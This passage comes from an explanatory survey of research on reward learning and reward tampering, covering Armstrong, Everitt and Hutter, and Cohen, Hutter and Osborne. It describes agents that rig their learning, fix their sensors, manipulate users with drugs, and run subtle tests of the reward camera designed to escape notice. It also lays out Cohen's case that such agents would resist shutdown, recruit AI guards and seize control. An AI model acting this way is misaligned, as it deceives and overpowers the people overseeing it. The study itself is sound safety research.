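A child who hears "banker" from the mother thinks the parents are equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D and the equal mix of R_B and R_D is R_B, as the original rule requires. But this way of assigning rewards is not a plausible account of what the parents want.

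Armstrong gave a more natural equivalent in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021). In it, a ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears each answer with the same probability as before, but now it has a single fact to learn, the ghost's opinion.

The two stories differ once the child gets more information. Suppose it finds the mother's diary and becomes 90% sure that she would say "banker", while the father's answer is still 50/50. Asking the mother is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, compared with 5.5 for asking the father, so the process has become riggable. If the child had found the ghost's diary instead, its expectations for both parents would have changed together. Armstrong concluded that unriggable but influenceable learning depends on a coincidence, and that extra information will usually disrupt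 it.

The converse also doesn't stop the chess agent from swapping its rewards and losing on purpose, because its uninfluenceable equivalent has the same optimal behaviour. That equivalent needs environments in which the coin would land differently depending on whether the agent had swapped its rewards, and Armstrong acknowledged that the enlarged set may have to include impossible environments like these. The safety of an uninfluenceable process therefore depends on whether the facts it learns from are the ones the designers cared about.

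### Finding the motive in a causal diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) approaches the same problem with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow shows that one thing may affect another, and a dotted arrow shows what the agent knows when it decides.

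An agent can have a motive to influence something only if, in the diagram, that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. If every path from that thing to a reward passes through another of the agent's own decisions, the agent's only motive is to make that thing more informative. A diagram can rule out a motive but can't establish one, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

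Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. The program that computes the reward gives each type of object a weight of +1 or −1, and at first it wrongly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the weights, but the agent can also flip either weight by standing on a particular tile. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both weights to +1 and collects everything. In the diagram, the agent's action affects the reward along two paths. One goes through the positions of the objects, as the user intended. The other goes through the weights and creates the motive to tamper.

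What the designers have the agent maximise determines whether the second path exists. In direct learning, which includes assistance games, the reward depends on the user's actual preferences. No arrow leads from the agent's actions to those preferences, and the user's feedback affects the reward only through the agent's later decisions. The agent then has a reason to make the feedback more informative and no other reason to influence it. This is Russell's conclusion, with its conditions spelled out:

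- The feedback must not itself change the state of the world.
- It must carry no information about how the world works, apart from what the user wants.
- The reward must not depend directly on the feedback.

The rule "update on what the programmer says" breaks the last of these conditions if the programmer's words determine the reward function used to measure the agent's success. A path then runs from the agent's action through the programmer's words and the learned goal to the reward. Armstrong compared the two approaches and showed that his framework can represent the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues by treating the user's true preferences as part of the environment. The terms differ slightly, since Everitt and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable if its expected output doesn't depend on the agent's actions, which is closer to what Armstrong calls unriggable.

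An agent can become able to influence what it learns when it gains a new ability. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, Armstrong considers a bot that asks forum users for a password and earns its reward when they enter it correctly. If the bot can send only one fixed message, it can only discover whether a user knows the password, but if it can send any message, it can tell the user the password.

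### The counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues showed that any reward-learning process can be made uninfluenceable by changing the question it answers. They compare three instructions about an envelope:

- Maximise the reward function that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change the past, so this is uninfluenceable.
- Maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own, so this is highly riggable.
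- Maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. This is uninfluenceable again, because anything the agent writes is no evidence of what would have been there without it.

To apply this in general, the designer picks a default policy, π₀, and defines the correct goal as whatever the original process would have concluded if the agent had followed that policy:

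P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h).

The agent doesn't have to follow the default policy, only to work out what it would have led to. For the child, the default might be to ask the mother, which makes her opinion the correct goal even if the child asks someone else. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the default could be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user corrects the weights can then predict that this default would have given it a reward for diamonds, and start collecting them.

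Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts with the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent gives each career a probability of one half until it reaches a parent, who tells it which career is correct. The researchers trained the agents 1,000 times for each setup using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. They compared a standard agent with a counterfactual agent whose default policy was to go straight to the mother. The counterfactual agent took the mother's answer as the true goal.

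| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own learned goal | Its true score | The counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
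| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the standard agent already knows that the mother will say "banker", it still walks to her, because its rule gives it the banker goal only after it hears her say so. It loses 0.4 in reward on the trip and learns nothing. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent doesn't ask. Until it hears the answer, its rule leaves half the weight on banking, so it can take the money and count half of the reward of 10. A Bayesian learning about the parents' opinion would have given banking no weight from the start.

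When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It learns the wrong goal whenever the parents disagree, which is half the time. The size of this loss depends on the choice of default policy. If the default had been to ask the father, his answer would have been the true goal and the standard agent would have earned its full 5.2. The experiment is better at showing how these learners misbehave than at testing whether the counterfactual agent learns what anyone really wants.

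### What the repair demands of the designer

The designer has to choose a default policy that would gather useful feedback without manipulating anyone, and the learned goal can be no better than the feedback that policy would have produced. The designer must also define the terms of the question. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process based on asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent", and that this may require solving the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols come to refer to things in the world.

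The agent has to predict feedback that nobody will ever give. According to Everitt and colleagues, it can learn to do this if the causes of the user's feedback are stable and work the same way in the actual and hypothetical worlds. But the designer avoids a difficulty of direct learning, which needs an explicit likelihood connecting feedback to preferences. The agent can't learn that likelihood from data because it never observes the preferences. Both methods can take a lot of computation.

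Neither method removes the motive to seek information. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about their preferences. The agent's goal can also give it a reason to manipulate people. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagined an agent with a fixed goal of making its teacher smile. This agent has nothing left to learn, so its learning process is trivially unriggable, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling.

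The hardest requirement to accept may be that the designers must settle so much in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A counterfactual agent may also ignore a correction the user actually makes if the user would not have made it under the default policy. This helps if the agent manipulated the user into making the correction, but it is harmful if the user has noticed a mistake in the design.

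Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with a second safeguard. The agent would plan as if its current learning process will stay in place, and ignore how replacing that process would change its later actions. It would then have no reason to prevent that replacement, and if the learning went wrong, the user could switch to a process that returns the current reward function.

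## The view that the agent may conclude the feedback itself is what people want

Russell's argument relies on the agent treating its reward as a report about something else, but the agent still has to work out what the report is about. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the agent may get this wrong in a way that leads to wireheading. People send a large reward to tell the agent that something in the world satisfied them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. It then has a reason to seize the feedback channel, even though it has followed Bayes' rule throughout and has not tried to steer its own learning.

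### The magic box

Michael Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagined a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. He assumed the number is always right, so that whatever goes wrong can't be blamed on the difficulty of measuring what people value. The designers point a camera at the display, a program reads the digits from the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can write down a model of the whole world for the agent, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

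At least two hypotheses would explain the rewards it has seen:

- The world hypothesis is that people want the number on the box to be high, so the reward is whatever the box displays.
- The channel hypothesis is that people want the signal itself to be high, so the reward is whatever number the camera sees.

Cohen calls these the "distal" and "proximal" models, because the box is further than the camera from the agent's computation. An agent sure of the world hypothesis will try to improve the world, since that is what the box measures, while an agent sure of the channel hypothesis can do better by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

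The agent can't learn from past experience which hypothesis is right. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been the same, so both hypotheses give the whole record the same probability. As with the forced "yes" in Christiano's dilemma, equal likelihoods leave the odds unchanged. An agent that starts 10% confident in the channel hypothesis will still be 10% confident after ten years of ordinary rewards.

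In other versions of the channel hypothesis, the reward is the number that travels down the wire after the program reads the picture, or the number in a particular memory cell. But a card in front of the camera changes all these numbers at once, so an agent that can't tell the versions apart can satisfy all of them by interfering at the camera.

### The value of one trial

Suppose that ordinary work earns 0.9 a step under both hypotheses. Holding up the card takes all the agent's effort, so it does no useful work and the box drops to 0. Seizing the channel is worth 1 a step under the channel hypothesis and 0 under the world hypothesis. If the agent assigns probability p to the channel hypothesis, seizing the channel permanently has an expected value of p a step. The agent prefers this over ordinary work only if p is above 0.9.

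The agent can also hold up the card for a single step and see what reward arrives. If it gets a 1, it keeps the card in place. If it gets a 0, it goes back to work. Over N steps, the expected gain from this plan compared with working throughout is

0.1 × p × N − 0.9 × (1 − p).

If the channel hypothesis is true, the agent gains 0.1 on every step. If it is false, the agent loses 0.9 once. For an agent that gives the hypothesis a 10% probability and has 1,000 steps left, the expected gain from the trial is 10 − 0.81, or about 9.2. At that probability, the trial is worthwhile whenever more than 81 steps remain. With a longer future, it is worthwhile at a much lower probability.

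| Steps remaining | Belief in the channel hypothesis above which the trial pays |
|---|---|
| 5 | 64% |
| 100 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009% |

In Cohen's setup, the agent always receives a 1 in the trial, because the computer passes on whatever the camera reads. That result is impossible under the world hypothesis, so the agent becomes certain of the channel hypothesis and leaves the card where it is.

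This doesn't violate the conservation of expected evidence. Before the trial, the agent saw a 10% chance that it would become certain of the channel hypothesis and a 90% chance that it would become certain of the world hypothesis, so its expected posterior equalled its prior. The rule constrains what the agent expects, and here its expectations were wrong. The learning process also seems to pass Armstrong's test for being uninfluenceable, because the agent discovered that the computer takes its reward from the camera, a fact about its environment that it had no power to change.

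### What the agent has to be like

This result follows from assuming that the agent thinks of the channel hypothesis, plans sensibly when uncertain, gives the hypothesis enough weight, and can test it without giving up much.

Cohen assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent will come up with hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do. People have thought of the channel hypothesis, so the agent will too. The best-known objection comes from Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that high reward during training need not produce what Turner calls a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The interviewers in Hear This Idea compared training to breeding dogs. If a breeder picks the best performer from each litter, later generations may perform well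 without any dog knowing there was a contest.

Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to learn in the first few attempts what counts as success in each game, so it must treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal. The agent can interfere with those observations, whatever they are called. He also thought it implausible that an agent could collect reward far better than any person without trying to.

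This reply is most convincing for agents that must learn new goals as they work. Cohen accepted that an agent could do some narrow tasks well without reasoning about what it is meant to achieve. Turner's essay is also narrower than its title suggests. A note added in 2023 limits it to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly and does not require a model that predicts reward. Cohen's argument is about agents that predict reward, at least implicitly.

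Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because natural selection rewarded people for having descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen answered that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser that can test a tendency only in people who have it. Sperm banks, for example, have not existed long enough for evolution to change how people behave. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test an agent on imagined situations and correct it before they arose.

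The next assumption is that an advanced agent understands the value of information and acts on it. An agent should test its two hypotheses if they are comparably plausible and it has a long future ahead, but not if it cares only about its next five rewards and thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other. The clearest objection is Cohen's own design for a pessimistic agent that does not plan this way. He therefore treats the assumption as likely but not certain. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless somebody deliberately builds one that doesn't.

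The argument also assumes that the agent has no strong initial bias towards the world hypothesis. Cohen thinks this assumption fails for a program that has only ever played chess. "Reward comes from winning" is a very simple hypothesis, while the channel hypothesis has to describe a planet with a computer on it, a simulated board, and a check on whether the program has won. A rational chess program would ignore something so complicated. But an agent that works in the wider economy needs to understand computers and cameras anyway, so Cohen argues that representing the channel hypothesis adds little complexity.

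Finally, the agent must be able to run the test without giving up much. A chess program would have difficulty finding any test, because it can only move pieces. A myopic agent, which cares only about rewards in the near future, has little time to benefit from the answer. Cohen accepts that the assumption may fail in both cases.

Another objection is that people might notice the test. If they respond by switching the agent off, it earns nothing from then on. In the example with 1,000 steps and a belief of 10%, the trial stops being worthwhile once the chance of this is above about 1%. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that puts little reward at risk. For instance, instead of displaying a 1, the agent could briefly make the camera read 0.91 while the box shows 0.90. The reward it receives would show whether reward follows the box or the camera, and people would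 be much less likely to notice.

### From tampering to taking control

An agent that has adopted the channel hypothesis and plans far ahead has a reason to make sure that people can never turn it off or remove a card it has put in front of the camera. Cohen sees no natural point at which the agent would stop. Raising the probability of permanent maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ is still an improvement, so the agent would build a defence against comets to achieve it.

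This leads to catastrophe only if the agent has some way of gaining that much control. Cohen assumes that it probably does if it has a rich enough set of possible actions and nobody could give a theoretical argument that gaining such control is impossible. One objection is that powerful groups have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard, but he is talking about agents much more capable than any such group. Better security for the wires would not reassure him, because he already expects the agent to need control of the world to protect its reward.

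He does describe a design for which the assumption would probably fail. The designers seal the agent and its operator in a room, and the agent cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. Sensors end the session early if the seal is at risk. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving it high rewards, but it would have no reason to affect the outside world after the operator leaves.

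The last assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one if winning is possible at all. People could try to offset this advantage by using other AI systems as guards. Cohen replied that guards trained with rewards would have the same motive, so the most capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. The interviewers suggested giving one agent the goal of thwarting another. Cohen thought this would be unstable, because a small advantage for either side, such as having people's trust, could decide the outcome.

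These last two assumptions determine how much damage the agent can do. An agent that can't take over anything could still learn the channel hypothesis and tamper with its reward, although Cohen doubts that open tampering would be its best plan if people could switch it off.

### Other ways of giving feedback

The same ambiguity arises without the magic box. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the research, describes an agent that receives a reward when its camera detects a person smiling. The agent may be uncertain whether the reward depends on the person or on the state of the camera. It can test this by gluing a photograph of a smiling person over the lens.

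In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen considered a person who types in how satisfied they are. The world hypothesis is that the reward comes from the person's satisfaction, and an agent that believed this would avoid seizing power if doing so would upset the person. The channel hypothesis is that the reward comes from the number entered at the keyboard, which gives the agent no such reason to avoid seizing power. A chatbot might learn its goal from hearing the user say that an answer was perfect. Even if it never considers any goal other than hearing such words, it can still consider whether a user has to say them or the microphone only has to pick them up.

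Designers must always turn their judgement into a physical event that the agent can detect, so the agent can always hypothesise that the event itself is the goal. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", a common name for cases where an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. He thinks it implies that a designer could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. In the magic box example, the reward is specified perfectly, but the agent still ends up covering the camera.

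One of the interviewers proposed showing the agent counterexamples. During training, the designers could put a card in front of the camera and press a button to signal that these rewards don't count. Cohen pointed out that the button press also reaches the agent as a physical signal, so the channel hypothesis can be revised to fit all the data by saying that the reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. The revised version is slightly more complicated than the original, while the world hypothesis hasn't changed. Cohen thought that enough such steps might make the channel hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and he wanted researchers to find out whether that could work.

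He and his co-authors also apply the argument to agents that learn from human behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games. Suppose a machine records people's actions and passes the recordings to the agent, which tries to infer what goal the actions served. The world hypothesis is that people chose the actions for their good effects on the world. The channel hypothesis is that people chose them to make human-like actions appear in the recordings, which the actions also reliably did. An agent that believed the channel hypothesis would take over the machine and keep it supplied with human-like actions.

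Cohen added that an agent might be more likely to dismiss the channel hypothesis from the start in this case. That seems right, since people almost never do things in order to have them recorded. The formal assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also rules out this confusion, because the robot observes the human's actions directly and the designers supply the list of possible goals. The problem can arise when someone builds the game, because a real robot sees the output of a sensor. The builder has to make sure that "the human's action" in the robot's model refers to what the person does and not to the recording.

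### When the true reward stays hidden

The agent with the magic box can settle the question because it observes what it is trying to maximise, whereas an agent in an assistance game never observes the true reward.

The reward maximiser can learn from the trial because the two hypotheses predict that it will receive different numbers. For the learner of a hidden goal, the hypotheses are about what people want, and both allow it to understand how a camera works. Both therefore predict that the camera will read 1 if the agent holds up a card with a 1 on it. The likelihoods are equal again, so the trial gives the agent no evidence about what people want.

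| | Reward maximiser | Learner of a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal it expects from the card under the channel hypothesis | 1 | 1 |
| Signal it expects from the card under the world hypothesis | 0 | 1 |
| Belief in the channel hypothesis after receiving a 1, starting from 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Expected gain from the trial over 1,000 steps | 9.2 | −0.8 |

The learner of a hidden goal loses 0.8 because it gives up a step of work worth 0.9 for a 10% chance that the card itself was worth 1. Russell's argument holds here. Cohen's claim that the agent will test the hypotheses and become certain of the wrong one does not carry over, at least for this kind of test. He said that an inverse reinforcement learner would have a similar incentive to run a somewhat different kind of test, but he did not say which kind.

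The ambiguity does carry over. Past feedback still fits both hypotheses, and now tampering can't refute either. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on its prior. In the example, it will seize the channel from the outset if it starts more than 90% confident in the channel hypothesis, and ordinary feedback will never change that.

An agent that assigns a much lower probability to the channel hypothesis may also tamper if it can pursue both goals. Suppose it can cover the camera and keep working, with a little extra effort. If this plan is worth 1 under the channel hypothesis and 0.89 under the world hypothesis, an agent that gives the channel hypothesis a 10% probability values the plan at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.901, slightly more than the 0.9 from work alone. The agent tampers as a hedge, without deciding that the signal is what people want. Losing the signal might make its work worse,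 and then the hedge would not be worthwhile. But a capable agent that has already learned most of what it needs, or has a second camera, might lose very little.

The learner of a hidden goal can investigate better by asking people how they feel about tampering, for example whether they would mind if it covered the camera. Suppose it expects people to object with 90% probability if they care about the world and 30% if they care about the signal. An objection would then reduce its belief in the channel hypothesis from 10% to about 4%, without it having to touch the camera. The reward maximiser lacks this advantage, because it can use an objection at most as a clue about which number will arrive next.

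Even so, questions can't rule out every version of the channel hypothesis. If the agent suspects that people act only so that human-like behaviour will appear in its records, then an objection is more human-like behaviour, and is as likely under that hypothesis as under the world hypothesis. Only the prior can keep that hypothesis improbable.

### Which hypothesis is simpler

A common proposal is a prior that favours simple hypotheses. The standard formal version gives a hypothesis that takes L bits to write as a computer program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves its prior probability. If the shortest program for the channel hypothesis is Δ bits longer than the shortest one for the world hypothesis, the prior odds of the channel hypothesis against the world hypothesis are 1 to 2^Δ.

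With the numbers used above and 1,000 steps remaining, the reward maximiser will run its trial unless the channel hypothesis is at least seven bits longer than the other hypothesis. With a million steps remaining, the gap must be at least 17 bits, and each doubling of the remaining time adds one more. For a chess program, the channel hypothesis would also have to describe a planet and a computer, which would take far more than 17 bits. For an agent that already has a detailed model of cameras and people, the two hypotheses may differ only in which object they point to, so a gap of 17 bits is much less certain.

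Cohen and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, prove a related result in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that suggests more data of the same kind won't help. They study a Bayesian program that learns to predict the actions of trusted people, and a second agent that maximises reward while staying close to those predictions. For any hypothesis about how the people behave, they construct a variant that matches it until some event first happens, then switches to maximising reward. Until then, the two make identical predictions, so the variant keeps its initial share of belief, which depends only on how many extra bits it takes to describe the event and the new behaviour.

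The world and channel hypotheses likewise agree until something comes between the box and the camera. A longer training record doesn't change the odds between them unless it includes such an event. Cohen and his co-authors show that, as the record grows, the number of bits needed to describe the simplest event still to come increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so even a very long record can leave simple events that haven't happened yet.

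None of this establishes which hypothesis is simpler. Cohen and colleagues point out that the goal of adding up a signal is very short to write down, which favours the channel hypothesis. The magic box example may understate this advantage, because the world hypothesis only has to point to the box's display. Without the box, it would have to describe what people value, which could take an enormous number of bits. But an agent that already has the concept of a person's intention could express the world hypothesis briefly, as "whatever the person was trying to report". The comparison therefore depends on which concepts the agent has when it forms its hypotheses about the goal.

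Which hypothesis the agent favours also depends on what it is trying to predict. A reward maximiser predicts the number it will receive, and almost everything it learns about cameras and wiring suggests that this number will follow the camera, so it may favour the channel hypothesis before it has run any trial. A learner of a hidden goal tries to infer what people care about, and facts about wiring are not evidence of that. What it learns about people from their books and conversations strongly supports the world hypothesis, if its model counts this as evidence.

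## Whether one model both predicts and interprets the feedback

Christiano's dilemma assumes that an agent uses the same probabilities to predict a person's answer and to interpret it. Designers could instead use a separate model for each task. Suppose one model correctly predicts that some action will produce a "yes", and the other treats every "yes" as sincere. The agent can then use that action to get a "yes" without ever discounting the answer. Everitt and Hutter worked out in 2016 what such an agent would do.

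### Value reinforcement learning

Value reinforcement learning keeps the reward signal of ordinary reinforcement learning but treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function. The agent takes one action, a, which leads to a state, s. The state includes the outside world and the condition of the agent's sensor. A judge looks at the state and gives it the reward that the true utility function assigns. The sensor may or may not pass this on accurately, and the agent sees only the reward r that the sensor reports.

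The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- The predictive distribution, B, is about what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of seeing reward r in that state. B takes the condition of the sensor into account.
- The inference distribution, C, is about what the judge values. It starts with a prior, C(u), over candidate utility functions, and it assumes that the reward the agent sees is always u(s), the true utility of the state.

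Under C, seeing r eliminates every candidate that would have given the state a different score:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) / C(r | s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise.

Here C(r | s) is the combined prior probability of the candidates that give the state a score of r. The agent forecasts the reward with B, interprets it with C, and values the action at

V(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × Σᵤ C(u | s, r) × u(s).

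The sum over u is always equal to r, because every candidate that survives the observation gives the state a score of r. The whole expression therefore reduces to

V(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r,

which is simply the expected reward. The agent was supposed to use the signal to learn about something else, but it ranks its actions exactly as a plain reward maximiser would, and it has the same motive to wirehead.

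### Losing at chess on purpose

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose. The agent considers two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, and gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. A loss is worth −1 under u₁, the true utility function, and 1 under u₂. The agent can also set its sensor to show any reading.

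Losing with an honest sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent would rather stay neutral. But it can also lose and make the sensor always read 1. B predicts that reading with certainty, and C interprets it as the judge's verdict on the loss, which could be 1 only under u₂. The agent therefore expects to become certain of u₂, under which losing is worth 1, so it loses on purpose.

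This learning process is riggable because the agent can choose an action that raises its expected belief in u₂ from 1/3 to 1. An agent that interpreted the reading with B's knowledge of the sensor would gain nothing, because it would know that a sensor fixed at 1 shows a 1 under either utility function. The odds would stay at two to one, and the loss would still be worth −1/3.

| Plan | Separate models | One model for both jobs | Separate models with the consistency constraint |
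|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | −1/3 | Forbidden |

### The consistency constraint

The last column shows Everitt and Hutter's solution, which keeps the two distributions but limits what the agent may do. They call an action consistency-preserving if, in every state it might lead to, both distributions give each reward the same probability:

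B(r | s) = C(r | s).

Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this test, because B gives a reading of 1 a probability of 1 and C gives it only 1/3. For any action that passes, B(r | s) cancels the C(r | s) in the formula for the posterior. The agent's expected posterior for each candidate is then equal to its prior, and the value of the action becomes

V(a) = Σₛ Σᵤ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s).

The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent has no reason to raise it for its own sake. In the example, staying neutral now has the best score, 0, and a loss scores −1/3.

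A practical advantage is that the designer doesn't have to list the possible forms of tampering or find where a neural network represents the sensor's condition. The agent only has to compare two probabilities it can already compute.

If the agent maximised the last formula directly, without the constraint, it would never learn as long as C(u) stayed fixed. If the designers updated C(u) after each reward, the agent would judge its plans by its current estimate and try to prevent later updates, much like the delivery robot that avoided its user.

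The constraint doesn't guarantee an accurate sensor. If the two utility functions in the example were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass the test after a loss, because each reading would still have a probability of one half. The agent would then learn the opposite of what the judge meant. Everitt and Hutter respond that the agent gains nothing from tampering that passes the test, and that tampering is unlikely to happen by accident because it usually takes deliberate effort.

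They also tested the design in a small simulation with 20 states. Each state combined one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensors: an accurate one, one that reversed the sign of the reward, one stuck at −3 and one stuck at 3. There were seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The agent could move directly to any state. A plain reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only among the states that passed the test, and under most settings these were exactly the states with an accurate sensor. The simulation confirms that the algebra works on this small scale, but the researchers had to tell the agent that the sensor was accurate in two particular states.

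### What the constraint requires

The agent needed those two states because the theorem assumes that B and C already agree whenever the sensor is honest. One way to meet this assumption is to start with B and find a prior C(u) that matches it. For each state known to be honest, the probability that B gives to a reward must equal the total prior probability of the candidates that would produce that reward. These conditions form a set of linear equations, and with seven rewards and ten candidates, two well-chosen states were enough to solve them. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding such states by running the agent in situations where it clearly can't tamper. They leave open how well the method works if no prior over the candidates fits B exactly.

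The other way is to start with C and add a model of how the sensor distorts the reward in each state. But a designer who had such a model could tell the agent to maximise the undistorted reward, and Everitt and Hutter fear that the model would be too hard to specify in most cases.

The choice of candidate utility functions also matters. A candidate can assign a high score to the sensor reading itself, which is a version of the channel hypothesis. Everitt and Hutter point out that such a candidate fits every reward the agent could observe, whether or not the sensor is accurate. They hope its prior probability will be negligible.

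The theorem also covers only one action and one reward. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) extends the analysis to agents that act over many steps. The reward predictor is the part of the system that learns what people want. If the agent and the reward predictor form a single Bayesian reasoner, the agent has no direct incentive to corrupt its data, meaning it can't gain by misleading the predictor into giving higher rewards. If they are separate, a test like the consistency constraint can remove the incentive, but sometimes no course of action passes the test.

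This can happen when the agent knows more than the reward predictor. Suppose the chess agent has read the judge's rulebook and is sure that a loss is worth −1, while the reward predictor still gives u₂ a probability of 1/3. Even an honest loss then fails the test, because the agent can foresee which way the predictor's belief will move. The test can't distinguish an agent that plans to deceive the predictor from one that knows what the predictor is about to learn. As a partial remedy, Everitt and Hutter mention comparing the predictor's expected belief with what it would be under some default policy.

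Despite these difficulties, they expected designers to keep the parts separate. Engineers can combine a separate reward predictor with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, while full Bayesian reasoning often takes too much computation.

### Taylor's reconstruction of Armstrong's agent

Jessica Taylor described a similar structure in 2016, while trying to state precisely Armstrong's claim that assistance games give an agent a reason to manipulate people. In her reconstruction, the agent has a model P of how a person will respond to each of its actions, and a model Q containing a prior over what the person values and the probability of each response given those values. The agent predicts the response with P and interprets it with Q, so P corresponds to B and Q to C.

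In her heroin example, the agent withholds the drug because it uses Q both to predict and to interpret feedback, and Q assumes that receiving heroin doesn't affect what people say about it. Now suppose the agent predicts feedback with P instead, and P correctly predicts that anyone who receives heroin will say they like it. The agent is then certain it will hear "yes", which under Q implies a 73% chance that the person likes the drug. Giving the drug is worth about 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5 = 2.3, compared with 0 for withholding it, so the agent gives it. It makes this mistake because P accounts for the drug's effect on what people say and Q doesn't.

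Taylor objected that, as far as she knew, nobody had proposed learning human values in this way. If this was the agent Armstrong had in mind, she thought he should say he was criticising this design, not assistance games. Christiano also found the design strange, since researchers would normally have the agent plan with a single model. If Q is a poor model of people, the agent will do badly anyway, and he didn't see what adding P would achieve.

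Armstrong rejected the reconstruction, but his description of the two models suggests why an agent might end up with both. P only forecasts behaviour, so an agent can improve it by watching people. Q connects behaviour to values, which nobody can observe directly. A capable agent could therefore make P very accurate while Q stayed as crude as the designers had made it.

Designers might build this split by default, even if nobody proposes it. Everitt and Hutter described the unconstrained version only to show why it needed a constraint, but they also warned that the most straightforward implementations of inverse reinforcement learning have the same weakness.

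### A smart actor and a fixed estimator

Rohin Shah accepted that an agent scored by a fixed updating rule will rig that rule. But in his 2020 exchange with Armstrong, he was puzzled about why anyone would pair a smart actor with a dumb estimator of what people want. Assistance games aim to have one system do both jobs, as does iterated amplification, which repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person who has the model's help. Shah noted that even if one regards iterated amplification as two systems, the assisted person acts as the estimator and is supposed to be the smarter of the two.

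He gave two reasons why an actor might be able to trick an estimator: the estimator's probabilities may be badly calibrated, or the actor may gain information that the estimator lacks. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report has an example that fits the second reason. A robot finds paperclips easier to make than pencils, so it asks its supervisor a leading question to which the answer will almost certainly be "paperclips". A simple reward predictor would treat the answer as evidence that the supervisor wants paperclips, but a more intelligent one would infer that the supervisor would have said "paperclips" whatever they wanted.

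Shah noted that an assistance game in effect trains the actor and the estimator together, so at the optimum the actor has no information that the estimator lacks. Training them separately could become more dangerous as agents improve. Everitt and Hutter suggest that an agent able to increase its own intelligence would probably not make its reward predictor more intelligent too.

### Armstrong's reply

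Armstrong replied to Shah that the problem can arise in a single system. The system can predict that a person who receives heroin will ask for more, infer from its assumptions that this person likes heroin, and conclude that supplying the drug is an efficient way to satisfy them. People would call this rigging, but the system has no concept of rigging, and its actions are consistent with its estimates.

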